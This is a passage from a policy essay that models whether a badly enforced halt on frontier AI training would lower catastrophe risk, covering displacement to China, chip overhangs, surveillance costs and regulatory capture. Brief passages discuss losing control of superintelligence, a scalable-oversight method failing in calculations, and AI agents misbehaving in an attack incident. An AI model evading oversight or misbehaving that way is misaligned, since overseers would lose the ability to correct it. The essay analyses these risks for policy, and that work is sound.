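$$0.10\times 0.4\times 1.5+0.01=0.07.$$

The halt lowers the risk from 10% to 7%, even though this government misses two-fifths of the development it has banned and makes that part more dangerous.

The result changes if the remaining work becomes much more dangerous. With $b=1.5$ the total is 11%, and the halt has done harm. The break-even point is

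$$b=\frac{p-d}{p(1-s)}-1=\frac{0.09}{0.04}-1=1.25.$$

In other words, the halt lowers the risk as long as the surviving development becomes less than 2.25 times as dangerous as before.

Whether a halt reduces risk also depends on how large the danger was at the start. If $p$ is only 1% and everything else is as in the first example, the halt raises total risk from 1% to 1.6%, because it removes 0.4 percentage points of AI risk but adds 1 point of political risk.

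The calculation so far leaves out the ordinary economic cost of a halt. To include it, let $c$ be the increase in catastrophe risk that people would accept to avoid that cost. The halt is then worthwhile only if $R+c<p$. If $c$ is one percentage point, the break-even value of $b$ in the first example drops from 1.25 to 1.

Reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would justify a very expensive halt. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at a deliberately low $1 million, extinction would cost $8,000 trillion, without counting future generations. A one-point reduction is therefore worth $80 trillion, or roughly eight months of world economic output. The three-point reduction in the first example would be worth about two years of output. If the estimates are anywhere near right, lost profits and slower growth are unlikely to be decisive reasons against a halt.

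But delay also means losing whatever good a safe superintelligence would do in the meantime. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that superintelligence could extend the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. A 3% chance of 1,400 more years gives an expected gain of about 40 years, so if the only options were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would raise the life expectancy of people alive today at any extinction risk below 97%.

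A halt is meant to be temporary, so its length matters most. Carlsmith notes that about 0.75% of people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, a halt that cuts the risk by three percentage points can last about four years before it causes more deaths among people alive today than it prevents. Bostrom uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, which would allow only about 14 months. Carlsmith's figure seems better for a short delay because it is the share of people who actually die in a year.

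Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of this calculation. Carlsmith gives them a lot of weight, and puts the chance of something else destroying civilisation during the wait at about 0.1% a year. On that basis, the same three-percentage-point reduction in risk would justify waiting 30 years.

### Who should want a weak halt

In the debate between Tegmark and Ball, the host asked both for their estimates of $p$. Ball said about 0.01%, but later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. Tegmark said over 90% if companies could keep legally launching superintelligence without anything like a drug regulator to stop them. He also said that Amodei has talked about 15 to 25%. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast that republished the debate, could not see any argument that would bring his own estimate below 1%.

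The table puts these estimates into the model, with the same government as in the first example ($s=0.6$, $b=0.5$, $d=1\%$).

| Estimate of $p$ | Whose estimate | Risk under the halt | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | Ball | about 1% | +1 |
| 1% | Labenz, as a minimum | 1.6% | +0.6 |
| 10% | The first example | 7% | −3 |
| 20% | Middle of the range Tegmark attributes to Amodei | 13% | −7 |
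| 90% | Tegmark, without regulation | 55% | −35 |

(They were not all answering exactly the same question. Ball had in mind AI systems taking over and killing large numbers of people, while Tegmark meant losing control.)

Everyone in the table could agree about how competent the government is and still disagree about the halt, because with these values it lowers the risk only if $p$ is above 2.5%. Ball would be right to call the halt dangerous if his estimate of $p$ is correct, and Tegmark would be right to call it a huge improvement if his is. They might argue at length about whether officials are competent without discussing the main reason they disagree, which is that they estimate $p$ differently.

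Their estimates differ partly because they disagree about what will happen when AI improves AI. Ball thinks every general-purpose technology has helped to improve itself, as when people used iron tools to make better iron, and none has escaped its makers' control. Tegmark replies that people were always involved in those improvements and slowed them down. Without people, he says, the process might look more like a nuclear chain reaction. Ball also thinks forecasters exaggerate harm because they imagine a society that doesn't adapt to the technology.

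Tegmark cites calculations he did with three students on recursive scalable oversight, a proposed way for people to control superintelligence. In their most optimistic scenario, the method failed 92% of the time. This is a reason to doubt the method, but it is much weaker evidence about the overall chance of catastrophe, which also depends on whether developers find a better method and whether anyone builds superintelligence before they do.

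A high estimate of $p$ cannot rescue every halt, however. When $s=0.6$ and $b=1.5$, the remaining 40% of development is 2.5 times as dangerous, so it carries exactly as much risk as all the development did before. The halt then adds $d$ and removes nothing, whether $p$ is 1% or 90%. More generally, a halt can reduce the risk only if

$$b<\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

If a government stops 90% of dangerous development, the rest could become almost ten times as dangerous before the benefit disappeared, but if it stops only 30%, the halt does net harm once the rest becomes about 43% more dangerous. This is a problem for the claim that weak control beats none, since weak governments are likely to stop only a small share. People who are very frightened of AI have as much reason as anyone to check whether a proposed halt passes this test.

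### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that stopping 60% of development removes 60% of the risk. That is roughly true if each developer's risk is independent of the others'. Suppose ten developers each have a 1.05% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 10%, and stopping six of them cuts it to about 4%. But suppose all ten use the same flawed method, and whoever first builds superintelligence will lose control of it. Stopping six may then only postpone the catastrophe. The benefit would depend entirely on what safety researchers managed to do with the extra time, which the model does not include.

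The value of $s$ is also constant over time in the model, although leakage would probably grow as developers learned to train powerful systems with fewer chips.

The model also treats $s$, $b$ and $d$ as separate, but a government could hardly change one without affecting the others. Searching more buildings for hidden chips would raise $s$, but it would also take more surveillance, which might raise $d$. The model also counts $d$ as though the abuse of power were as bad as extinction, so someone who thinks a lasting dictatorship would be half as bad would need to halve $d$. Carlsmith is sceptical that anyone can safely ignore the danger of permanent authoritarianism, so he would presumably not set $d$ near zero.

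Some benefits are also missing. Bostrom mentions that campaigning for a pause might increase funding for safety research even if no pause followed. A halt could also give governments time to prepare for dangers other than loss of control, such as AI-assisted biological weapons.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

An obvious objection is that this reasoning could justify almost anything, because if the loss is large enough, even a minute chance of preventing it seems to outweigh any ordinary drawback. In a story Bostrom published in 2009, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon promises his victim an immense reward tomorrow in return for the wallet today. The victim does not believe him, but the mugger can always name a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Critics suspect that advocates of a halt use human extinction in the same way.

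Most advocates reply that the chances they have in mind are not minute. A 10% risk of extinction is far greater than the chance that the mugger's promise is true, and most people would refuse to board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. Even Ball's 0.01% is not negligible, since it means 800,000 expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive. That might justify spending a good deal on safety, but not the halt in the table, which at Ball's estimate makes catastrophe about a hundred times more likely.

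The expected-loss argument does not justify every measure to halt AI, because the power to halt it could itself lead to an enormous loss. Anyone who counts small chances of disaster from AI also has to count small chances of disaster from that power.

Carlsmith accepts part of the objection. He faults advocates who talk as though restraint would be worthwhile at a risk of 1% or less, without asking how fast safety research is reducing that risk. A halt can lower a 1% risk by at most one percentage point. For people alive today, that reduction would justify about 16 months of delay at the present death rate, if superintelligence would have saved everyone who died in that time. It would justify about ten years if the only danger counted against delay is that some other catastrophe destroys civilisation. A halt longer than the limit set by either measure would do more harm than good on that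 measure, even with perfect enforcement.

He is wary for the same reason of advocates who would lift restraint only after a formal proof of safety or something close to unanimity among experts. (The *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for "broad scientific consensus", so whether the criticism applies to it depends on how broad that has to be.)

A harder version of the objection is that the numbers have little support. Ball invented his, Tegmark's rests partly on one method of control, and there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a better one. Yet in the model, changing the number from 1% to 10% turns a harmful halt into a useful one. It seems wrong for a guess to have so much influence over such a drastic law.

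A government that lets training continue is also relying on a guess about $p$, so it cannot avoid the problem by refusing to guess. It can do more to improve its estimates of $s$ and $b$ than its estimate of $p$. Officials can test how many chips they can find and study what happened to banned work in other industries without knowing how likely superintelligence is to kill anyone.

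## The case that a badly enforced halt adds danger

People who hold this view think a halt that stops some developers and misses others could leave the world worse off than no halt. They may also think AI is dangerous. In terms of the model above, they expect a weak government to stop a small share of development and make the rest much more dangerous.

Much of the case dates from a debate on an online forum in September 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute had asked AI companies for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, replied that any pause governments were likely to adopt would leave out some countries, let chips keep improving, and raise the risk of catastrophe. Matthew Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that a pause with no end date would eventually need a worldwide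 police state. David Manheim supported an international moratorium in *What's in a Pause?* (2023) but doubted that anyone could yet monitor or enforce one.

### Displacement

Displacement means that forbidden work moves elsewhere instead of stopping. Belrose expected illegal labs to stay in the countries that had banned training and rent computers in countries that had not. She also expected other governments to try to attract AI investment while their rivals paused development.

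Barnett compares this to tax havens. Most governments would like a high minimum tax on capital, but any country that undercuts the others attracts money, and repeated international efforts have not ended the practice. He thinks an AI haven would gain far more than a tax haven, and might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

Muhammad Amir, a security researcher, gives a more recent example in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (Australian Institute of International Affairs, 2026). He says that AI capability "migrated rather than disappeared" when Washington restricted chip sales to China. He also notes that when the US government made Anthropic suspend its most capable models in June 2026, the company pointed out that rival systems had the same vulnerability.

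The comparison with tax havens is weak because a country can become a tax haven with little more than a change in its laws, while an AI haven needs tens of thousands of chips and the electricity to run them. The governments with authority over the few advanced chipmakers could forbid them to supply a haven. Displacement to a country that already has the chips or can make its own, which mostly means China, is therefore a much bigger problem. A halt would also have to forbid a country's companies from training models on rented chips abroad, since they could do that without relocating staff.

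### Selection

A halt may also eventually leave a careless company in the lead, because careful companies obey the law while careless ones look for ways around it. Manheim gives this as a reason against one country or company stopping alone. Similarly, Belrose expected the researchers least concerned about safety to go to work for foreign labs, perhaps remotely.

Amodei says in his second essay that this would matter because whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it and whether the developer is willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong.

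Selection for careless developers is strongest when restraint is voluntary. A law that applies to every American company weakens this effect, because even careless leading companies have far too many chips to hide. The leading companies may not be especially careful anyway. Amodei says that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A secret lab would probably still be worse, since it could hardly invite outside evaluators or report its accidents.

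The evidence on whether a halt would drive researchers abroad is mixed. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025, and that Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much. But those researchers stayed while the most exciting work was in America. A halt would end much of that work, so the figures are weak evidence of where they would go afterwards.

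Selection between countries is harder to prevent because American law does not bind Chinese labs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) reports evidence that Chinese labs tend to rush out their models, while Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months.

### If the United States stopped alone

According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026), David Sacks made the usual objection when he said that America led China by no more than nine months, and perhaps only six, so "every month counts". Amodei partly agrees. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, and wants them to widen the lead first. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

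Reports from the second half of 2026 disagree about the size of the US lead over China in AI. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, which Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described as performing near the frontier at 40% lower cost. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) said K3 had practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3%.

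The gap looks larger when measured in time. 80,000 Hours says China's best models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap may grow to nine months as American restrictions tighten. A 3% gap and a six-month gap can both be correct, because months of progress may add only a few points once the best models score near the top of a test.

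As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, analysts usually measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. If American companies stopped, the important question would be how long Chinese labs would take to reach the point where the Americans had stopped. That could take longer than these figures suggest, because Chinese labs have depended on American progress.

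They do this partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves effort by riding close behind another. Followers can also buy training data more cheaply a few months after the leaders have used it, and they can read about methods that worked or steal them. The leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that this should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months and that distillation cuts that lead by about half.

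AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) concludes that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker models to copy and fewer methods to steal. It estimates that the American lead is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted.

This argument depends on how much Chinese labs can still copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data copiers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If the defences work, Chinese labs would already have lost most of what they could copy, so a halt would take less away from them. They would also start further behind. ChinaTalk doubts that the defences will be enough, because resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign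 proxies, and anyone who uses a model to write code can still see the code and the steps it took.

China might also lose less than these estimates suggest if copying is overrated. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that copying probably can't make up for a tenfold difference in compute, partly because a follower who learns a new method still has to spend months on a new training run. On that view, more of China's progress is its own and would continue through an American halt.

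Most of the encouraging research is about slowing AI development, a much milder measure than halting it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese rival, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. The US lab could therefore spend some of its compute on safety and still keep up. Under a halt, its extra compute would not produce better models.

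The Institute for Progress's figures give a sense of the difference. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about

$$\frac{13}{4}\approx 3.3\ \text{months}.$$

If American labs used only a quarter of their present compute for development, they would lose two doublings, or six and a half months. That would leave them with half their lead, before accounting for any copying. If they used none, they would eventually lose the whole lead.

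So a halt in the United States alone could last only about a year, unless Americans were willing to let China take the lead. AI Futures accepts this and would have the US speed up again if China were about to overtake it. People who mainly fear extinction may still think the year is worth a lot, since nobody would train a more capable model until Chinese labs had caught up. But if the main fear is an authoritarian government with the best AI, the halt would seem to use up the lead that protects America.

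The end of that year could be especially dangerous. Anthropic, in a 2026 paper on AI leadership, wants democracies to have a commanding lead by 2028 to avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck" race. A halt that lasted until China caught up would end in that kind of race, with American companies restarting in a hurry.

But a country that keeps racing may also lose its lead. Parrack points out that the lead means little if China can steal a finished model overnight, and thinks slowing down would give American labs time to improve their security. AI Futures agrees, and suggests that slowing down while improving security could even leave the US further ahead when the most powerful systems arrive.

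China might also decide to stop. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express, 2026) describes a mathematical model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which two countries race to build AI. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. In the model, a greater fear of catastrophe changes the follower's behaviour, but cutting off its chips does not. The official reaction to Amodei's plan shows little sign of such fear. The state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

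### Whether Beijing could enforce a halt

Suppose China's leaders did agree. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, enforced by national regulators. These regulators would be adequately independent of politicians and could shut down training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies.

China's regulators answer to the Communist Party, and their enforcement of AI rules tends to come in campaigns that follow the leadership's priorities. If the leadership wanted a lab to keep working in secret, regulators could not stop it.

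Local officials might also protect a lab against Beijing's wishes, because they benefit from the growth and investment that a successful AI company brings. During a national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their industries. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors.

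Regulators may not need to be independent, though. China's civil nuclear industry has a good safety record by most accounts, even though its regulators sit inside ministries led by the Party. The International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects sites in China. An AI treaty could likewise rely on competent central inspectors and foreign checks.

China's leaders have shown that they can stop a company. In November 2020 they blocked the stock-market debut of Ant Group, a giant payments company, two days before trading was due to start. They could probably shut the country's best-known AI labs at least as quickly as the US government could shut America's. It would be harder to convince the US government that they had done it, and that no secret project had taken over the work.

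### Chips that pile up

A halt on training may not stop companies from buying chips or manufacturers from improving them. Belrose noted that most proposals in 2023 did not restrict hardware research. She assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every two and a half years, so the same money would buy 16 times as much after ten years. If the halt then ended all at once, companies could skip several intermediate models and train a far more capable one.

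Belrose thinks almost all of the risk of losing control comes from sudden jumps like this. If each model is only a little more capable than the one before, developers can find and correct its faults before building the next. AI Futures favours a slowdown but worries about unused chips, which it calls "dry tinder". It has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" for international agreements, to prevent a sudden surge if one collapses.

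The jump might be smaller than it sounds. At 3.3 months per doubling, Belrose's sixteenfold improvement after ten years equals about 13 months of progress at today's speed. A one-year halt in which companies' compute doubled would lead to a jump of about three months. Both figures exclude any better training methods that researchers discovered during the halt, which companies could use as soon as it ended. AI Futures also warns that companies might use a pause to generate training data for later.

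A government could reduce the jump by limiting chip production as well as training, or by raising the compute threshold gradually when it lifts the halt. Belrose doubts that politicians would be so careful, because progress in other countries would pressure them to lift the halt quickly. Barnett has the opposite concern, that governments would see the jump coming and keep extending the halt to avoid it, which would make the eventual jump even larger.

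### Barnett's police state

Barnett thinks that if governments kept extending a halt, it would become harder to enforce every year. Based on Carlsmith's median estimate of the human brain's computing power, he thinks developers should eventually be able to train an AI system as capable as a person with only about $10^{24}$ FLOP. That much computation cost around $1 million in 2023, and it would keep getting cheaper.

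The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban raised chip prices by 1,000%, to 11 times their previous level, about three and a half halvings would undo the increase, and chips would be back to the old price within 7 to 10 years. Methods may improve faster than hardware. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given result in computer vision halved about every nine months. Much of this progress comes from small experiments and published papers, so he thinks a government that wanted to stop it would have to police what people ordinarily regard as free speech.

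Barnett concludes that a halt lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state. To show what that might involve, he quotes Bostrom's scenario in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that officers can monitor. Barnett says his conclusion is uncertain. He would accept such a state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he did not think the evidence for one was good enough.

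A five-year halt would not need anything like this. DeepSeek used about three times Barnett's $10^{24}$ FLOP to train V3, and the model was still far below a human in general ability, so the low-compute training he describes had not arrived by then. His hardware forecast is also doubtful under a serious ban, because chip prices fell in an industry that could sell its products freely and pay for new factories with the profits. His point about research is harder to answer, because people can devise better training methods without a factory, and even MIRI's agreement would require governments to forbid some research.

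Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of an indefinite halt, meaning one that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. He also expected calls for strict rules to grow as AI improved. Those calls have grown, but Congress has not passed a law to stop training.

### Safety research without new models

Belrose's other main objection was that a pause would hold back the safety research it was supposed to help. Safety researchers learn by testing ideas on real models and correcting what goes wrong. Under a pause in 2023, they could have tested nothing more capable than GPT-4. Belrose pointed to the years before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose AI systems to study and produced mostly theory, which she thinks taught them very little.

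Amodei now similarly thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. But he thinks current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

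The Hugging Face attack supports him, at least for a short halt. Researchers now have real cases of misbehaving agents, and they could study the models responsible during a halt. Belrose's objection could become serious again if more capable models fail in ways that current ones don't, because researchers would then learn less and less from old models. Her objection also applies now if safety researchers need a permit for every experiment, as she expected they would, so a government that halted training would need to avoid restricting work on existing models.

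### False assurance

A halt may also persuade people that the danger has passed when it has not. Politicians would move on to other problems, and companies and donors might spend less on safety. Manheim suspected that a voluntary six-month pause might be only a "smokescreen", with companies carrying on as before and releasing their models slightly later. The public would see fewer new products and might assume that development had stopped.

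Companies could also keep improving their models without breaking the law. Belrose expected them to exploit the definition of a forbidden model, for instance by building models that stayed under a size limit but used that size more efficiently. An official who checked only whether models met the limit would find no violations.

In 2023 Manheim wrote that an immediate pause was not "possible to monitor, much less enforce". He still wanted governments to immediately build the capacity to monitor AI. He also wanted them to pass laws that would, from 2025, ban new models larger than GPT-4 unless an international body had reviewed them, but no such ban took effect.

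Manheim's doubt is weaker today for American companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, and AI Futures thinks the US government could already make American companies pause with almost no preparation. It suggests that harsh penalties and protected interviews with staff might be enough to detect cheating. The doubt remains much stronger for a foreign government's own project, because its staff may have nobody they can safely tell about cheating.

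There is little direct evidence that a halt would make people complacent. A government could guard against complacency by publishing what its inspectors had and had not checked. If it announced that nobody had inspected 40% of the known chips, people would have less reason to relax.

### What would show early in a real halt

Some of these effects would be visible within months, so a government could respond to them before they had done much damage.

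| Effect | Early sign | When it might appear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Displacement abroad | New orders for chips and electricity in countries without a halt, or American companies renting data centres there | Within months |
| Selection | Companies that register late or dispute the definitions, and researchers who resign to join foreign labs | Within weeks or months |
| China catching up | New Chinese models that go on improving at the old speed | After two or three releases, perhaps six months |
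| Chips piling up | Rising chip sales, or more chips sitting idle | Every quarter, in company accounts |
| Weaker safety research | Long waits for permits and fewer experiments on the best existing models | Within a year |
| False assurance | Possibly nothing until someone reveals a forbidden model | Unknown |

The speed of Chinese labs would be especially informative. If their progress slowed soon after American companies stopped, AI Futures would probably be right that Chinese labs depend on copying, and the US could wait longer. If they continued at the same speed, Sacks's concern about each month of delay would seem much more justified, and the government would have perhaps half a year left to negotiate or restart.

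Secret projects and false assurance are much harder to detect, because a halt that works and one that companies are evading may look the same to inspectors. A government could at least test its inspectors by arranging an unannounced training run in a registered data centre and seeing whether they find it.

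## The case that the power to halt would be captured or misused

A government's power to stop frontier training would be worth a great deal of money to AI companies and would give officials a great deal of influence. Some critics of a halt worry more about who would control a working halt than about whether it would fail.

Critics fear that companies might lobby to weaken a halt until it stops almost nothing, or that the leading companies might keep the rule strict and use it to shut out rivals. They also fear that officials might use it to punish a company they dislike, or to keep the best AI for the army. A flat halt is less exposed to some of these dangers than a licensing system, and more exposed to others.

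### Why an industry might want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek regulation out, and that governments then run it mainly for the industry's benefit. An industry could ask for cash instead, but a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it, so the industry often gains more if the state keeps new firms out.

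Stigler's main example is the American limit on oil imports. By his figures, the quotas cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, while the oil industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But refiners would have had to share the cash with every newcomer. Stigler found similar behaviour where companies needed a licence to operate. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, had not let in any new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for federal licences, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling while freight traffic grew.

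Voters put up with this because each loses only a little and has no reason to study the matter. The industry gains a lot and will work hard to unseat a politician who refuses it.

ProMarket, an online magazine from the research centre named after Stigler, has published the obvious criticism that he overclaimed when he wrote that this happens "as a rule". He did allow for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey.

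In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle explained how such laws win public support. Baptists want the government to close bars on Sundays for moral reasons. Bootleggers want the same law because drinkers will then buy from them. Regulators are content with it because it is easy to administer. Glaeser and Shleifer used the same Sunday ban to show why a weak state can enforce a simple rule, so even a simple rule can serve a private interest.

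People who fear extinction would support an AI halt on moral grounds, but others could support it for profit. The most likely to do so are the companies that already own the best models, since a halt leaves existing systems in use. So far, however, Amodei and Altman have asked for slower progress rather than a halt, presumably because a halt would also stop the new models their investors are paying for.

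### Telling capture from ordinary influence

Harvard professors Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a strict test for regulatory capture, quoted in The Regulatory Review's *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured* (2016). The regulation must repeatedly favour the industry over the public interest, and the industry must have intended this and acted to bring it about. Critics are quick to conclude that a company has captured the regulator when it gains from a rule, but that gain alone does not meet the test.

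In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) say they think scholars have often diagnosed capture on weak evidence. They compare this to convicting a man of killing his father because neighbours heard the two quarrelling a few days earlier. The quarrel gives the police a reason to question the son, but is nowhere near enough to convict him. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that it would come to share the railways' views. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, although it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted.

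However, the test may be too strict to be very useful. According to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Carpenter and Moss admit that probably no case meets it without controversy, because people disagree about what the public interest is, as they certainly do with AI. So a lack of proof that companies had captured a halt would not be very reassuring.

It is more useful to ask whether a captured rule still does more good than harm. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, call capture "weak" if it does and "strong" if it does not. If a rule has benefits $B$ and costs $K$, and capture reduces its value by $C$, then in the simplest version capture is strong when

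$$B-K-C<0.$$

They think strong capture is rare, and that only strong capture justifies abolishing a rule.

The risk model used earlier shows how much capture or misuse would cancel out the benefit of a halt. In its first example, the halt lowers the total risk from 10% to 7%. If lobbyists cut the share of dangerous development it stops from 60% to 50%, the total would be 8.5%, which is still better than no halt. At 40%, the total would return to 10% and the halt would be useless. If the share stayed at 60%, the halt would do net harm only if the risk from officials abusing their power rose from 1% to more than 4%.

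### Ball and Tegmark on what the law would say

How easily a halt could be captured depends a lot on whether lawmakers can write one that doesn't involve issuing permits. Dean Ball and Max Tegmark spent a large part of their 2025 debate, which Cognitive Revolution republished, on this question.

Ball first argued that lawmakers would have to define superintelligence in a statute to ban it, and he expected any definition to catch systems that people would want. He imagined a future model, "GPT-7", that has solved the open problems of mathematics, sped up several sciences, and writes code and reasons about law better than anyone alive. He guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030 without posing the dangers Tegmark fears. In practice, he said, lawmakers would allow the next model and forbid the one after it because that one sounded too scary.

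Ball then argued that a ban would create a monopoly. In his view, nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it, so a ban would have to exempt one approved group, perhaps a cartel of governments. He thinks that group could be dangerous too.

Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. Drug regulators make a company show independent experts that a medicine's benefits outweigh its harms, without listing every birth defect it must not cause. A government could similarly sort AI systems into classes, with few requirements for a translation program and strict ones for a system that might escape control. He also mentioned nuclear reactors, whose builders must calculate that a meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody could make such a case for superintelligence yet, so nobody would get permission to build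 it. He said the *Statement on Superintelligence* was deliberately vague because experts can work out the wording once enough people agree that they want a ban.

Ball answered that Tegmark had now described a licensing system, and that regulators can't ask anyone to prove a negative. Aviation officials check definite things, such as the materials in a turbine, rather than requiring proof that a plane will never crash. Ball doubted that anyone could list the equivalent checks for a general-purpose model. In the meantime, he said, everyone whose business or job AI threatened would lobby the regulator to block useful systems. Tegmark agreed that it could get "very political" and offered to start with a single requirement, that a company make a good quantitative case that its model will not overthrow the US government.

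Ball had the stronger argument in this exchange. Tegmark avoided the problem of definition by replacing the ban with a permit system, which is much easier to capture. Ball said at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the ban itself.

A compute threshold would have been a better answer because it requires no definition of superintelligence and no expert judgment about whether a model is safe. Ball's complaint about GPT-7 still applies, since a limit on training compute cannot separate dangerous models from useful ones, but an official could apply the limit without being lobbied over each model.

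The monopoly also arises only if the government makes the exception, because a halt with no exceptions lets nobody build the next system. Such a halt would also prevent researchers from testing more capable models, so pressure for an exception would probably grow the longer it lasted. Some people who fear AI want an exception. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, described his "maximal proposal" in a comment on Maxwell Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024). All research on human-level AI would take place in one United Nations project, and member countries would vote on each major training run. That is fairly close to the cartel Ball described, although a diverse group of governments would watch it.

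### Companies that weaken the rule

Moss and Carpenter think that companies now push to reduce regulation much more often than to extend it. They call the result corrosive capture.

A licensing system gives companies many chances to influence the regulator. Suppose a permit for one training run would earn a company an extra $10 billion in profit. The company could then justify spending up to $100 million to raise its chance of approval by one percentage point, and it would have the same incentive at its next application. The House Republicans' bill would give the federal testing centre $100 million for a whole year. Under a flat halt there are no applications, so companies would have to change the law itself, which is harder to do quietly.

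Kokotajlo says the appeal of calling for a pause is that he thinks it is harder to capture than a more nuanced policy. He says he left OpenAI partly because he had become disillusioned with the rules then under discussion, which combined tests of models with measures to reduce whatever risks the tests found. He expected those rules to lead to a "selective pause" that spared the big companies.

But companies would fight harder to stop a halt from passing, and lobbying can influence even a simple numerical limit. Stigler studied the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when railways were losing business to them. Texas and Louisiana allowed a lorry to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but just 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Nationally, limits were stricter where railways specialised in the short journeys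 that lorries did best, and looser where farmers owned many lorries and where the roads were good. These three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheeled lorries.

Carpenter and Moss warn against inferring capture from correlations like these, though the Texas rule is hard to explain any other way. Any policeman with a scale could enforce such a weight limit, yet the railways still seem to have influenced where it was set. A lobbyist who got a compute threshold raised from $10^{26}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP would achieve more than one who won a permit for a single company.

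Exemptions can also weaken a broad law. Tabarrok's example is the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the effects of projects before approving them. American environmentalists fought for the law, but it is now holding back clean energy because it has exemptions for oil and gas and none for solar or wind farms. MIRI's draft treaty already contains some exemptions, and every company would want its own system to qualify for one.

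The industry's recent political spending is consistent with corrosive capture. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict state AI laws and the politicians who support them. But Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. So the industry is not the united lobby that Stigler's theory predicts, at least while the proposed rules are mild. Anthropic might well join the opponents of regulation if Congress seriously considered a halt. These sums also don't show whether the money has changed any politician's vote.

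It is harder to tell whether the voluntary accord that six AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026 is a case of capture. The accord leaves training alone, so it looks like the weak substitute for a law that companies would want. But the White House was not offering a stricter rule for them to weaken, and Anthropic, one of the signatories, had asked for more only weeks before. Showing capture would require evidence that the companies had talked officials out of something stronger. The accord is better evidence that the companies will accept auditors when the law doesn't penalize them for what the auditors find.

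### Leading companies that use the rule against rivals

A rule can help large companies even when nobody designed it to. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's point that large, established companies can afford to get a drug approved far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, but the cost of complying drove many smaller banks out of business. Licences for AI training would probably have the same effect, because OpenAI can pay 200 people to prepare a safety case and a start-up cannot.

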